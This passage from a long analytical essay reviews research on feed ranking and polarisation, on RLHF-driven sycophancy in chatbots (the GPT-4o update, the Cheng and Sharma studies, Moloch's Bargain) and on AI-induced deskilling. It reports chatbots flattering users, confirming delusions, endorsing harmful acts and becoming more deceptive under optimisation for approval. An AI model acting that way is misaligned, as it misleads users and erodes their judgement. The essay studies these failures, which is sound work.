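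Ten days is short, however. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) compared five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X over six months around the same election. Other researchers had submitted three of the designs to a competition. The 9,386 participants installed a browser extension, which randomly assigned each of them to one of the alternatives or to the platforms' own ranking.

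Several of the designs used bridging-based ranking, which favours posts that appeal to people who usually disagree. One of them asked a language model to score each political post from 1 to 5 for its value to an average Democrat and to an average Republican, and used the lower of the two scores:

$$\text{bridging score} = \min(s_D, s_R)$$

Suppose one post scores 5 with Democrats and 2 with Republicans, and another scores 3 and 4. Both total 7, so a ranking based on total score would treat them equally. Their bridging scores are 2 and 3. The system required at least 3 from both sides, so it would accept only the second post. Two other designs moved posts up for qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and one also moved insults and outrage down. The last two added news from a range of outlets and posts that contradicted political stereotypes.

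The researchers pooled the five alternatives, as they had planned to before the trial:

| Outcome | Average effect |
|---|---|
| Affective polarisation | −0.027 SD |
| Gap in warmth towards the two parties | −1.5 points out of 100 |
| Trust in people generally | +1.7 points out of 100 |
| Positive experiences on the platforms | −0.038 SD |
| Active time on Facebook | −0.37 minutes a day |
| Active time on Reddit | −0.20 minutes a day |
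| Active time on X | +0.32 minutes a day |
| Well-being, news knowledge, empathy with opponents, support for political violence | No detectable effect |

This trial comes closest to the test that the strong claim requires, because it compared the same products optimised for different targets, assigned people at random and ran long enough for them to adapt. It suggests that the platforms' own rankings leave people slightly more hostile than other rankings would. It is weaker evidence that optimising for engagement creates the hostility, because some of the alternatives added material that an ordinary feed would not contain.

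The finding on polarisation is also statistically fragile. The study had ten planned main outcomes. Even if none of the rankings had any effect, ten independent tests would produce at least one result below the usual 5% threshold about 40% of the time, though these outcomes were not independent. The estimated effects of all five alternative rankings were in the same direction, which is reassuring. But only the ranking that added news (−0.044 SD) and the one that raised constructive posts while lowering toxic ones (−0.042 SD) had statistically significant effects individually. Fewer than half of the participants completed the final survey, though those who dropped out did not differ noticeably between the groups.

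The rise in time spent on X is surprising, because any change should have reduced it if X's ranking had been the best possible for keeping people on the site. Stray and colleagues conclude that some platforms could do better for society without losing engagement, but they do not know why X differed from the other two. Their bridging score for Democrats and Republicans was an exception to the pattern, reducing time on X and having no clear effect elsewhere.

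Users reported a slightly worse experience under the new rankings when surveyed about meaningful connections, useful information, upsetting incidents and content that seemed bad for the world. Most of the decline came from the designs that added news and stereotype-breaking posts. News is often depressing, and these designs also displaced posts from accounts that people had chosen to follow. In the Twitter audit's simulation, ranking posts by what users said they wanted had the opposite problem, because it removed their political opponents from the feed. The posts that please a reader can evidently differ from those that make her less hostile, so a better measure of user satisfaction would not settle how a platform should handle politics.

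### Misjudging what other people think

Feeds could also increase hostility by making other people seem more hostile than they are. In an online group of 100 neighbours, for example, 90 might post something mild once a week while ten post something angry twenty times a week. That makes 90 mild posts and 200 angry ones, so the angry 10% of neighbours write 69% of the posts. A newcomer who judges the neighbourhood by its posts will think it much angrier than it is. She may then keep her own moderate opinion to herself, which makes the group look angrier still.

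This can happen without ranking, so a chronological feed does not prevent it. Engagement-based ranking can make it worse if angry posts attract more replies. The distortion may also come from readers. William Brady and colleagues found in *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks inflates beliefs about intergroup hostility* (2023) that people who read political tweets judged the writers to be more outraged than the writers had reported being. People who relied more on social media for political information overestimated the outrage more.

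The design that added stereotype-breaking posts was meant to correct such errors. Its creators cite research showing that people think their opponents' opinions are more extreme and more uniform than they are. People also expect their opponents to see them as less human and less democratic than the opponents do, and they overestimate how harshly their own side would punish them for engaging with the other side.

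The design had no statistically significant effect on polarisation, and it made users' experience worse by 0.064 SD. None of the five designs changed people's estimates of how much their opponents supported political violence. Misperception may still matter, because a few surprising posts a day may not be enough to overturn an impression formed over years. Removing the cause of the distortion might work better. The feed in the trial described by Northwestern University gave less prominence to toxic posts and very frequent posters, which would make what users see more representative of the public.

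### Whether small effects matter

An effect of 0.027 SD moves someone from the median to about the 51st percentile. The result was close to the threshold for significance, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from just above zero to about 0.05 SD. Most people would not notice a change of this size in themselves or in anyone they know.

*It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the team's own summary of the trial, uses a more flattering comparison. The gap between how warmly Americans feel towards their own party and towards the other has widened by about 0.6 points a year for four decades, so a reduction of 1.5 points reverses two and a half years of widening. That is about 6% of the 24 points the gap has grown by at that rate. The trend is also older than Facebook, so feeds can't have started it, though they may have added to it since.

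The sceptical case is therefore strong if the trials measured everything that matters, but there are reasons to think they did not. The browser extension worked only on desktop computers, while most people read social media mainly on their phones. Participants' friends and relatives also kept their ordinary feeds. If less hostile people share fewer hostile posts, changing everyone's feed at once would have a larger effect than changing a few thousand scattered feeds.

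A simple model shows how much larger. Let $d$ be the direct effect of a new ranking on one person, and let each person also move by a fraction $m$ of the average change among the people around her. If everyone gets the new ranking, the average change $\bar{x}$ satisfies

$$\bar{x} = d + m\bar{x}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \bar{x} = \frac{d}{1-m}.$$

If the extension reached only a third of what participants read, and the effect grew in proportion, reaching all of it would triple the effect to about 0.08 SD. If $m$ is 0.5, the total would then be 0.16 SD, six times the measured effect. On the thermometer, that would be about 9 of the 24 points. If $m$ is 0.1, the total would be only 0.09 SD. Nobody has measured $m$, and people already set in their views may respond less to each extra post, so the true multiplier could be well below six.

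Creators' incentives could matter more than either. Politicians have no reason to write differently when a trial alters a few thousand feeds, but they do when Facebook changes everyone's. The parties in Poland and Spain that turned to attacks after 2018 said they were responding to such a change. If a platform rewarded bridging posts, people who want an audience might write more of them.

If a bridging score decides who is seen, creators will learn what scores well, and the platform might also get imitations of bridging content. Stray's team encountered a mild version of this problem before anyone had tried to exploit their system. They had to drop a classifier for nuance because it mostly detected the length of a comment. A politician's staff would quickly discover a flaw like that. Incentives are therefore a reason to expect a platform-wide change to have a different effect from the trial's,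 perhaps a very different one, but not necessarily a larger one.

The other argument for taking small effects seriously is that they last. Interventions such as watching a video or talking to a political opponent reduce the gap in warmth by 5.4 points on average, but their effects tend to fade, whereas a platform can run a ranking indefinitely. In its summary, the team calls the effects of an algorithmic change permanent and potentially compounding. The trial supports only the claim that an effect was still present after several months of continuous use. It did not test whether the effect keeps growing, or what would remain if the platform changed its ranking back.

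### What hostility does to collective action

How much these numbers matter depends on whether hostility makes a society less able to act together. For example, if a flood is coming and the governor tells people to leave, those who despise her party may suspect a trick and stay. Legislators whose voters loathe the other side may then find it harder to agree on repairing the levees. Stray and colleagues cite research that links affective polarisation to lower social trust, weaker support for democratic norms and greater difficulty in governing.

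Much of that research is correlational, and experiments have given reasons to doubt it. In *Does affective polarization undermine democratic norms or accountability? Maybe not* (2023), David Broockman, Joshua Kalla and Sean Westwood changed how people felt about the other party and found no resulting change in their support for democratic norms. People can apparently dislike their opponents intensely and still want them to have a fair election. The actions of party leaders may matter more than how their voters feel about the other party.

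The ranking trial partly fits both views. Polarisation fell, but support for political violence and empathy with opponents did not change, as Broockman and his co-authors might have predicted. The rise in general trust is more encouraging, because trust in strangers is closer to what people need in an emergency than warmer feelings towards a political party. However, trust was a secondary outcome, and people who report more trust in a survey won't necessarily do more to help their neighbours in a flood.

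Part of the fall in polarisation came from people feeling less warmly towards their own party. This counts as an improvement on the index, but whether it helps depends on what those people do next. A voter who has become less devoted to her party may be more willing to hold it to account, or she may stop volunteering and voting.

Some hostility is useful. If a town's water makes children ill and the council denies it, residents who post furiously about it help the town. A ranking that reduces outrage could push their posts down along with the insults, letting the council ignore the problem for longer. Stray and colleagues say they aim to make conflict constructive, not to remove it. To do that, a classifier would have to distinguish anger that warns people of a danger from anger that only makes them despise each other, though both may be expressed in much the same words.

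## Chatbots trained on user approval

A feed can flatter a reader only with posts that other people have already written, whereas a chatbot writes its answer for her alone. If she asks whether she was right to walk out of her sister's wedding, a chatbot trained to please her can defend her decision using details of what happened, such as the seating plan or the speech.

### How ratings become a training signal

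Developers first train a language model to predict text and then adjust it to give better answers. One common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. The developer trains a second model, called a preference model or reward model, to predict these choices, so that it can score answers nobody has rated. The developer then adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. According to *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of the chatbot Claude, many developers now also train on material generated from written principles, but human feedback still plays a central role.

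The score is a proxy for the rater's choice, which is a proxy for the quality of the answer. Raters usually judge an answer before anyone has acted on it. Someone who asks for advice about a quarrel may like the answer at first and regret following it days later, but only the first opinion enters the data. Raters were also more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views, according to an analysis of preference data cited in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026).

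Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when such a bias makes a chatbot more sycophantic. Let $r(x,y)$ be the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The standard model of comparisons assumes that a rater prefers $y$ to $y'$ with probability

$$P(y \succ y') = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))}},$$

so if raters lean towards one kind of answer, that kind gets a higher score. The developer then raises the chatbot's average score while limiting how far it departs from its original behaviour, $\pi_{\text{base}}$. The ideal solution is

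$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)},$$

where a larger $\beta$ means stronger optimisation.

Suppose a user wrongly believes that antibiotics will cure her cold. Before this training, the chatbot agrees with her 30% of the time and corrects her otherwise. If 60% of raters prefer the agreeing answer, training multiplies the odds of agreement by $(0.6/0.4)^\beta = 1.5^\beta$. The chatbot then agrees 39% of the time at $\beta = 1$, 76% at $\beta = 5$ and 96% at $\beta = 10$. If 60% of raters prefer the correction instead, the same training cuts agreement to 5% at $\beta = 5$. RLHF can therefore turn a mild preference among raters into a large increase or decrease in flattery, depending on which answer they prefer.

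A few very high scores can also reverse the effect of optimisation on agreement. Suppose every correction scores 1, nine in ten agreeing answers score 0, and the rest, which are unusually charming, score 3. Corrections score better on average. Light optimisation at $\beta = 0.5$ lowers agreement from 30% to 26%, but at $\beta = 2$ agreement rises to 71%, because the exponential gives so much weight to the charming answers. A developer who tested the chatbot only after light training would see agreement fall and be wrongly reassured.

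In their experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that answers agreeing with the user often scored higher, and that optimisation then shifted behaviour in every configuration they tested. They propose subtracting a penalty from the score of answers that endorse a false belief, just large enough to keep flattery from rising above its original level. This requires someone to know which beliefs are false, which a doctor can judge in the antibiotics example, but it is much less clear who could judge the wedding example.

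### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users and also ended up "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". By Sunday 27 April the company had concluded that something was wrong, and that night it changed ChatGPT's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

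Short-term approval affected both the training and the decision to launch. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In the company's early assessment, this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The other changes included how the model used its memory of past conversations, so the ratings may not have been the only cause. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said more simply that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

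Before the launch, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The model also did well on automated tests, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the results of the user trial and automated tests, and launched it.

The Decoder, summarising a New York Times investigation, reports that this version won the user tests because people came back more often, and that the team responsible for the model's tone had warned that it was sycophantic. OpenAI says its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy. The accounts conflict on what the company knew, but in both, managers put users' approval ahead of their own experts' doubts.

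If people did return more often to the flattering version, return visits are a weaker sign of benefit for chatbots than they seemed to be for feeds. In Kleinberg and colleagues' two-selves model, the reflective self decides whether to open an app, so returning suggests that the user expects to benefit. A user who received flattering advice may return after careful thought because she believes the advice was good, whether or not it was.

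The withdrawal is also evidence against the fifth premise, that nobody reliably corrects the loss. OpenAI reversed the change within days and promised to test for sycophancy before later releases. But The Decoder describes a backlash against absurd flattery, and milder flattery might not have provoked one. It adds that the restored version also had problems with sycophancy. Experts told Fortune (2025) that the problem affected the whole industry and that solving it fully would take substantial changes to training.

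The New York Times also identified nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, according to The Decoder. Nine went to hospital and three died. These cases are a reason to investigate, but they cannot show how many of the crises would have happened without the chatbot. An experiment with ordinary users can at least measure the effects of flattery.

### Advice after a quarrel

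In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 leading models endorse what a user has done or plans to do. These endorsements are often hard to spot. In an example from Stanford University (2026), a user asked whether he was wrong to pretend to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed. The model called his actions "unconventional" and attributed them to a genuine desire to understand the relationship.

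The paper's headline result is that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, which seems to mean 49 percentage points. On everyday advice questions, people endorsed the action 39% of the time, and the models averaged 48 points higher, or about 87%, more than double the human rate. These rates include only answers that took a side, about 900 of some 3,000 for a typical model.

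The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. They chose posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, so the human endorsement rate was zero by design. The models sided with the poster 51% of the time. They also endorsed 47% of a set of harmful or dishonest actions, which included copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document.

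Three experiments with 2,405 Americans then tested the effects. In the first two, participants imagined being someone in a quarrel whom the forum's readers had judged to be in the wrong. They read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. Participants in the third described a real quarrel of their own and discussed it over eight rounds with a chatbot that either took their side or didn't. All participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they felt they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for instance by apologising.

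| Effect of the sycophantic reply | Imagined quarrel, warm or neutral tone | Imagined quarrel, reply labelled AI or human | Participant's own quarrel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Feeling in the right | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

A friendly tone made no difference to these effects, so a developer could not remove them by making the chatbot sound colder. Participants trusted a reply less when it was labelled as coming from an AI, but it influenced their judgement just as much. When participants wrote to the other person in the quarrel, 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a sycophantic one.

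Participants nevertheless rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and, in the two experiments for which the paper charts the result, were 13% more willing to consult the same source again. A company that trained a chatbot on these ratings would reinforce the replies that left people less willing to apologise. This is unusually direct evidence for the third premise, because participants were assigned at random and the same replies that raised the ratings also reduced willingness to apologise, which the ratings don't measure.

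However, the comparison is between praise and criticism. No group received a neutral reply or no reply at all, so some of the gap may come from criticism making people more willing to apologise than they would otherwise have been. Cheng and colleagues say they tried neutral replies, but that readers often took them as approval.

Another weakness of the live experiment is that nobody established who was at fault in the participants' own quarrels. Some participants were presumably in the right, and a chatbot that told them so did not distort their judgement. The evidence of distortion is stronger in the imagined quarrels, where the effects were larger but participants had no relationship to lose. All three experiments measured intentions straight after reading, so they can't show whether anyone later failed to apologise to a real friend.

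*Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter to *Science* by Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University, accepts that the experiments are causal but questions their interpretation. Simanaitis (2026) reports in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* that Meng argued strangers' comments may be a poor baseline because people flatter each other too. Meng also warned that less sycophantic systems might seem less empathetic and so attract fewer users. The objection to comparing models with people is fair, since a woman's best friend might also have told her that she was right about the wedding.

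In their published response, Cheng and colleagues agreed that no single baseline is ideal, because people use the same chatbot as an adviser, an editor and an assistant. They defended the use of strangers by saying that users often see chatbots as neutral outsiders, and that judgements from paid online workers gave similar results. The objection does not affect the three experiments, which compared one reply with another and needed no human baseline.

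### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

An experiment with flattering replies cannot show how often such conversations happen. Sharma and colleagues looked for them in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked for Anthropic, which makes Claude.

They define a person as situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements are not truly her own, or her actions conflict with her values. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot about her partner's text messages. If it declares, based on two messages, that he is manipulating her, it may distort her beliefs. If it tells her to put self-protection first when she cares more about loyalty, it may replace her value judgement with its own. If it writes a break-up message that she sends unchanged and later disowns, her action conflicted with her values.

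The definition is close to that of agency, but it concerns what happens in one situation rather than a person's lasting capacity. The woman could send a message she regrets and still be able to write her own the next day.

Researchers cannot determine a user's values from a transcript, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. A smaller model removed the clearly irrelevant conversations, then Claude Opus 4.5, one of Anthropic's models, rated the rest from "none" to "severe". The rates below are from Anthropic's summary of the study.

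| Potential distortion | Severe cases | What counts as severe |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 1,300 | The chatbot confirms a delusion or invents information |
| Value judgements | 1 in 2,100 | The user systematically hands over moral judgement |
| Actions | 1 in 6,000 | The user hands over many decisions in several parts of life |

Milder cases were much more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 conversations for each kind. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with under 1% of those about software, which made up around 40% of use. If Claude's rate applied to a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of those conversations would have severe potential to distort beliefs.

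Distorted beliefs came more often from the chatbot agreeing with what users already thought than from invented facts. In one group of conversations, users described relatives, colleagues and intelligence services plotting against them, and Claude replied with words such as "CONFIRMED". Users usually asked for such verdicts and seldom objected to them. The researchers found signs that users had actually adopted a false belief in 0.048% of conversations and had acted against their values in 0.018%. Some had sent a message that Claude drafted and then wrote that "it wasn't me".

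Most importantly for training, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. This held for all three kinds of disempowerment potential, in a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations. Ratings fell below average where users showed signs of having acted against their values. The method partly explains this, because expressions of regret counted among those signs. Users who had apparently adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings, as one would expect of people who did not know the beliefs were false.

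The higher ratings do not prove that users liked the disempowering element. Users did not see an alternative answer for comparison, and the minority who give a thumbs up or down are not typical. But the pattern held across topics, so a tendency to rate personal conversations more generously than technical ones does not fully explain it.

Sharma and colleagues then tested whether a preference model would pass this tendency on. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and used the preference model to select the best answer from samples of increasing size. If the preference model favoured disempowering answers, their share of the selected answers should have risen as the samples grew, but it did not change noticeably.

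This result weakens the simplest argument against approval training. The preference model, which Anthropic had trained to favour honest and harmless answers as well as helpful ones, did not amplify the bias in users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It did not correct the bias either, so a chatbot that already tended to give the answers this bias favoured would have continued to. The program that classified the answers was also inconsistent, which could have hidden a small effect in either direction.

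The rates are uncertain. More than 95% of the classifier's ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so a "severe" rating counted as close even if a person had chosen "moderate". Errors matter most for rare events. If the classifier wrongly marked one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors would account for about two-thirds of the severe cases of distorted belief. The classifier could also have missed cases. The researchers saw each conversation in isolation, so they could not tell when someone acted on advice and never mentioned it again. Other companies' chatbots may have higher or lower rates.

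The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Anthropic does not know why. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or they may have had fewer ordinary failures to rate as the models improved, which would make personal conversations a larger share of the sample.

### Four weeks with a chatbot

Any lasting effect on agency or relationships would take more than one conversation to appear. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Cathy Fang and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI followed 981 people as they used ChatGPT for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics.

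People who spent more time with the chatbot each day were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people. The researchers did not assign the amount of use, though, so loneliness may have led people to use the chatbot more. They did assign the type of conversation and whether the chatbot used voice or text, with mixed effects. Personal conversations slightly increased loneliness compared with freely chosen ones, but tended to reduce emotional dependence. Voice seemed to help at first compared with text, but the advantage shrank among heavy users.

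Every group in the trial used a chatbot that OpenAI had trained in part on human approval, so the trial cannot show whether chatbots make people lonely, or whether one trained on a different target would do better. Sharma and colleagues cite two other randomised trials of sustained use, neither of which found a clear long-term benefit to users' psychological or social well-being. If chatbots were as good for people as their ratings suggest, the trials would probably have found some benefit.

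### Deferring to a good adviser

Asking for advice and taking it can be a sensible use of agency. A patient who lets her doctor choose between two drugs still runs her own life, and a man who writes badly may express himself better with help. Someone who asks a chatbot to settle a minor dispute may prefer to think about more important things. On this view, high ratings for conversations in which people hand over decisions indicate good service.

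Sharma and colleagues accept much of this. They count deference as disempowering only if it leads to false beliefs, or to judgements and actions that conflict with the person's values. In their view, losing a skill need not be disempowering, for example when a sailor who relies on satellite navigation forgets how to steer by the stars. They also acknowledge that the high ratings could reflect a robust human desire to defer.

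Deference is reasonable only if the adviser's verdict depends on the facts. Suppose a woman thinks it equally likely that she was right or wrong to leave the wedding. A candid friend would say "you were right" 90% of the time if she was, and 20% of the time if she wasn't. Hearing those words from the friend should raise her confidence to

$$\frac{0.9}{0.9+0.2} \approx 82\%.$$

If a flattering chatbot would approve 95% of the time when she was right and 85% of the time when she was wrong, its approval should raise her confidence to only 53%. But if she thinks the chatbot is as candid as her friend, she will be 82% confident.

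Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments seem to have made this mistake. They often described the sycophantic model as objective, fair or honest, and flattery had a stronger effect on those who thought their adviser more objective. People who defer because they have misjudged their adviser exercise less agency than they think. A chatbot that told users when they were wrong would give them a better reason to rely on it, so the remedy is not necessarily to seek less advice.

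The two studies use different standards for good advice. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, the better chatbot told people that they had behaved badly. In the preference-model test, Sharma and colleagues counted a direct answer to a question about values as disempowering and preferred answers that referred users back to their own values. By that standard, a chatbot that told someone to apologise to her sister could fail even if the advice was excellent. Respecting a user's agency sometimes requires a direct answer, particularly if she has asked for one, with enough of the reasoning that she can reject the answer if she disagrees.

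Some users want comfort rather than a judgement. A nurse who complains about her manager after a long shift may already know that she was partly to blame. Sympathy does her no harm if she recognises it as sympathy, but training a model only on her approval does not teach it to distinguish sympathy from a factual judgement.

### What chatbot companies have reason to reward

Cheng and colleagues doubt that the market will correct sycophancy, because users prefer it. The Decoder's account of OpenAI supports their view. It reports that the company measured ChatGPT's success mainly by daily and weekly return rates. In October 2025 its head of product warned staff of severe competitive pressure, and the company aimed to raise daily users by 5% by year's end. OpenAI had also restored a warmer tone after users complained that GPT-5, the successor to GPT-4o, was less friendly.

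Competition could also push a model beyond flattery. For *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), Batu El and James Zou of Stanford trained language models to win over simulated audiences as sellers, election candidates and social media users. Their headline results compare the models after this training with the same models before it:

| Task | Gain in the target | Accompanying change |
|---|---|---|
| Selling products | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
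| Winning votes | 4.9% higher vote share | 22.3% more disinformation, 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Social media posts | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation, 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour |

The models became more deceptive even though they were instructed to stay truthful. We would expect this if the third premise were true, but the audiences were language models, which may be easier to fool than people or may reward different things. The percentages are relative to the original rates, so disinformation could nearly triple without appearing in most posts. Unlike real sellers and politicians, the simulated ones did not face complaints, lawsuits or lost reputations.

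Developers say they are aiming for something better than immediate approval. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), it said it cared less about time spent than about whether users accomplished what they came for, though it still tracked how often they returned. Anthropic reports that sycophancy has declined from one generation of its models to the next, but its summary of the Claude study gives no figures. The company adds that reducing sycophancy would not be enough, because users often hand over their judgement without being flattered.

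Advertising changes what a company earns from a long conversation. A subscriber pays the same whether she sends ten messages or a thousand, and each message costs the company money to answer. If the company sells advertisements beside the answers, further messages can bring in revenue. OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT for some American users. It promised the advertisements would not influence the answers and said it did not optimise for time spent. Anthropic said the following month that Claude would remain free of advertising.

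OpenAI's promise covers the most obvious abuse, in which a hotel pays for the chatbot to recommend it. It would not prevent the more indirect effect of a company's managers choosing between two versions of a model partly by how often people came back. Subscriptions create some of the same pressure, because users who stop returning eventually cancel.

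## What automation does to skill and judgement

A chatbot could leave its users less capable even if it never flattered them. If it writes a man's letters well enough, he may stop writing them himself, and after ten years he may no longer be able to. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge analysed this problem in industrial plants and aircraft in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She observed that designers automate a job because they consider people slow and unreliable, but they can automate only the parts they know how to. They leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

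Automation makes both of those tasks harder. An operator who seldom runs the plant by hand gets worse at it, yet she has to take over when the plant is behaving strangely and the work requires the most skill. People's attention also drifts after about half an hour of watching a display on which almost nothing happens. If engineers reduce emergencies from twelve a year to one every five years, the plant is far safer, but an operator handles six emergencies over a thirty-year career instead of 360. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training.

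She also pointed out that the first people to supervise automated plants had learned by running them manually, and that their successors would not have that experience. She recommended regular periods of manual control and practice on simulators, though a simulator can reproduce only the faults that somebody has thought of. According to *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, the US Federal Aviation Administration similarly recommended in 2013 that pilots minimise their use of autopilot, because they were relying on it too much.

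Deskilling is the loss of a skill someone once had. A trainee who has always worked with the machine may never acquire the skill, so a refresher course could not restore it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion when it is wrong, and it can affect an expert whose skills are intact. A pharmacist who knows the right dose may still approve the wrong one because the software has already filled it in.

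### Colonoscopy with the software switched off

Doctors use colonoscopy to find and remove adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced AI software that marks suspected growths on the screen during the examination. As part of a randomised trial, the software was active on some days and off on others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) uses this arrangement to compare how well 19 doctors performed unaided in the three months before the software arrived and the three months after.

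| | Before, unaided | After, unaided | After, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Share that found at least one adenoma | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

The unaided detection rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the fall remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. Even with the software on, doctors found adenomas in a smaller share of patients than they had before it was introduced, although that difference was not statistically significant after adjustment.

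The figures also cast some doubt on the case for the software. Budzyń and colleagues cite a review of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised detection by about 8 points on average. Those trials compared patients examined with and without AI over the same period. In Poland, the same comparison would show a 3-point gain from the software, even though detection across all patients had dropped from 28% to 24%.

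The study was observational, and the number of colonoscopies rose at the same time, from 795 to 1,382. Poland had suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested in comments published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that the extra workload might explain the result. Data on how long the doctors spent looking would help to settle this, but the researchers had none. The two centres with the highest initial rates also had the largest falls, a pattern that chance alone would tend to produce.

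It is unclear how much the missed growths mattered. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed at about 0.06 per colonoscopy. But that is only 40 or 50 growths in each period, so the study could easily have missed a real change.

If the software did cause the fall, the doctors may have grown used to help and looked less carefully without it. Budzyń and colleagues suspect this too, and they cite a mammography experiment in which doctors' detection got worse when they expected AI support. Romańczyk also suggested that overreliance was partly to blame (Rogelberg, 2025). Lack of practice is an unlikely explanation, because the doctors had an average of 28 years' experience and still did nearly half of their colonoscopies unaided. If their attention slackened, "deskilling" may be the wrong word, since they might recover it quickly, whereas someone who has lost a skill has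 to relearn it.

### Programmers learning a new library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied a skill that people had not yet learned. They recruited 52 programmers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a package of ready-made code for running several operations at once. They had 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio as fast as they could. All could search the web, and a randomly chosen half also had a chatbot that could write the complete solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

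The group with the chatbot averaged 50% and the group without it 67%, according to Anthropic, which employs Tamkin and supported the study through a fellowship programme. The chatbot group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance. The largest gap in scores was on debugging questions, which ask why a piece of code fails. During the tasks, programmers without the chatbot had run into a median of three errors and had needed to work out what was wrong, while those with it had run into a median of one.

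Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the chatbot users by how they had used it:

| Use of the chatbot | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it check and fix their code repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
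| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The people who asked about concepts learned about as much as those without a chatbot, and took no longer. This is weak evidence that anyone can avoid the loss by asking better questions, because the groups were tiny and the participants chose how to use the chatbot. A programmer who is curious about Trio will probably both ask more and remember more.

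The experiment lasted about an hour and tested people immediately afterwards, so it can't show whether the gap would persist over months of work. The participants also had little reason to master a library they might never use again, and the instruction to hurry probably encouraged them to delegate. A professional who needed Trio for her job might take more care. But Shen and Tamkin expect a larger loss with newer tools that write whole programs with little human involvement.

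Interviews and surveys suggest that programmers notice something similar at work. Most of the junior developers interviewed for *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) said that learning through AI tends to be shallower than learning by reading and trial and error. In 12 of 13 accounts, juniors had stopped asking senior colleagues how to implement something and consulted them only on matters such as business rules and project conventions. Engineers surveyed for *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) reported reading documentation less when they used AI. These are people's impressions of their own learning. Some of the engineers were also improving at other skills, such as designing software and directing AI agents.

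### Two chatbots in a mathematics class

Bastani and colleagues tested whether a chatbot's design affects how much students learn. In the autumn of 2023 they ran four sessions in about fifty classes at a Turkish high school, with nearly 1,000 students. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, and students practised on a set of problems and then took an exam on similar ones without any help. The researchers assigned each class to practise with only its notes and textbook, with a plain chatbot, or with a tutoring chatbot.

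Both chatbots ran on the same model, GPT-4, with different instructions. The plain version had to follow the student's instructions and help them solve the problem. The tutoring version had to ask what the student had tried, offer a hint, and never give the full solution. It also had the correct answer and a list of common mistakes, both of which teachers had prepared.

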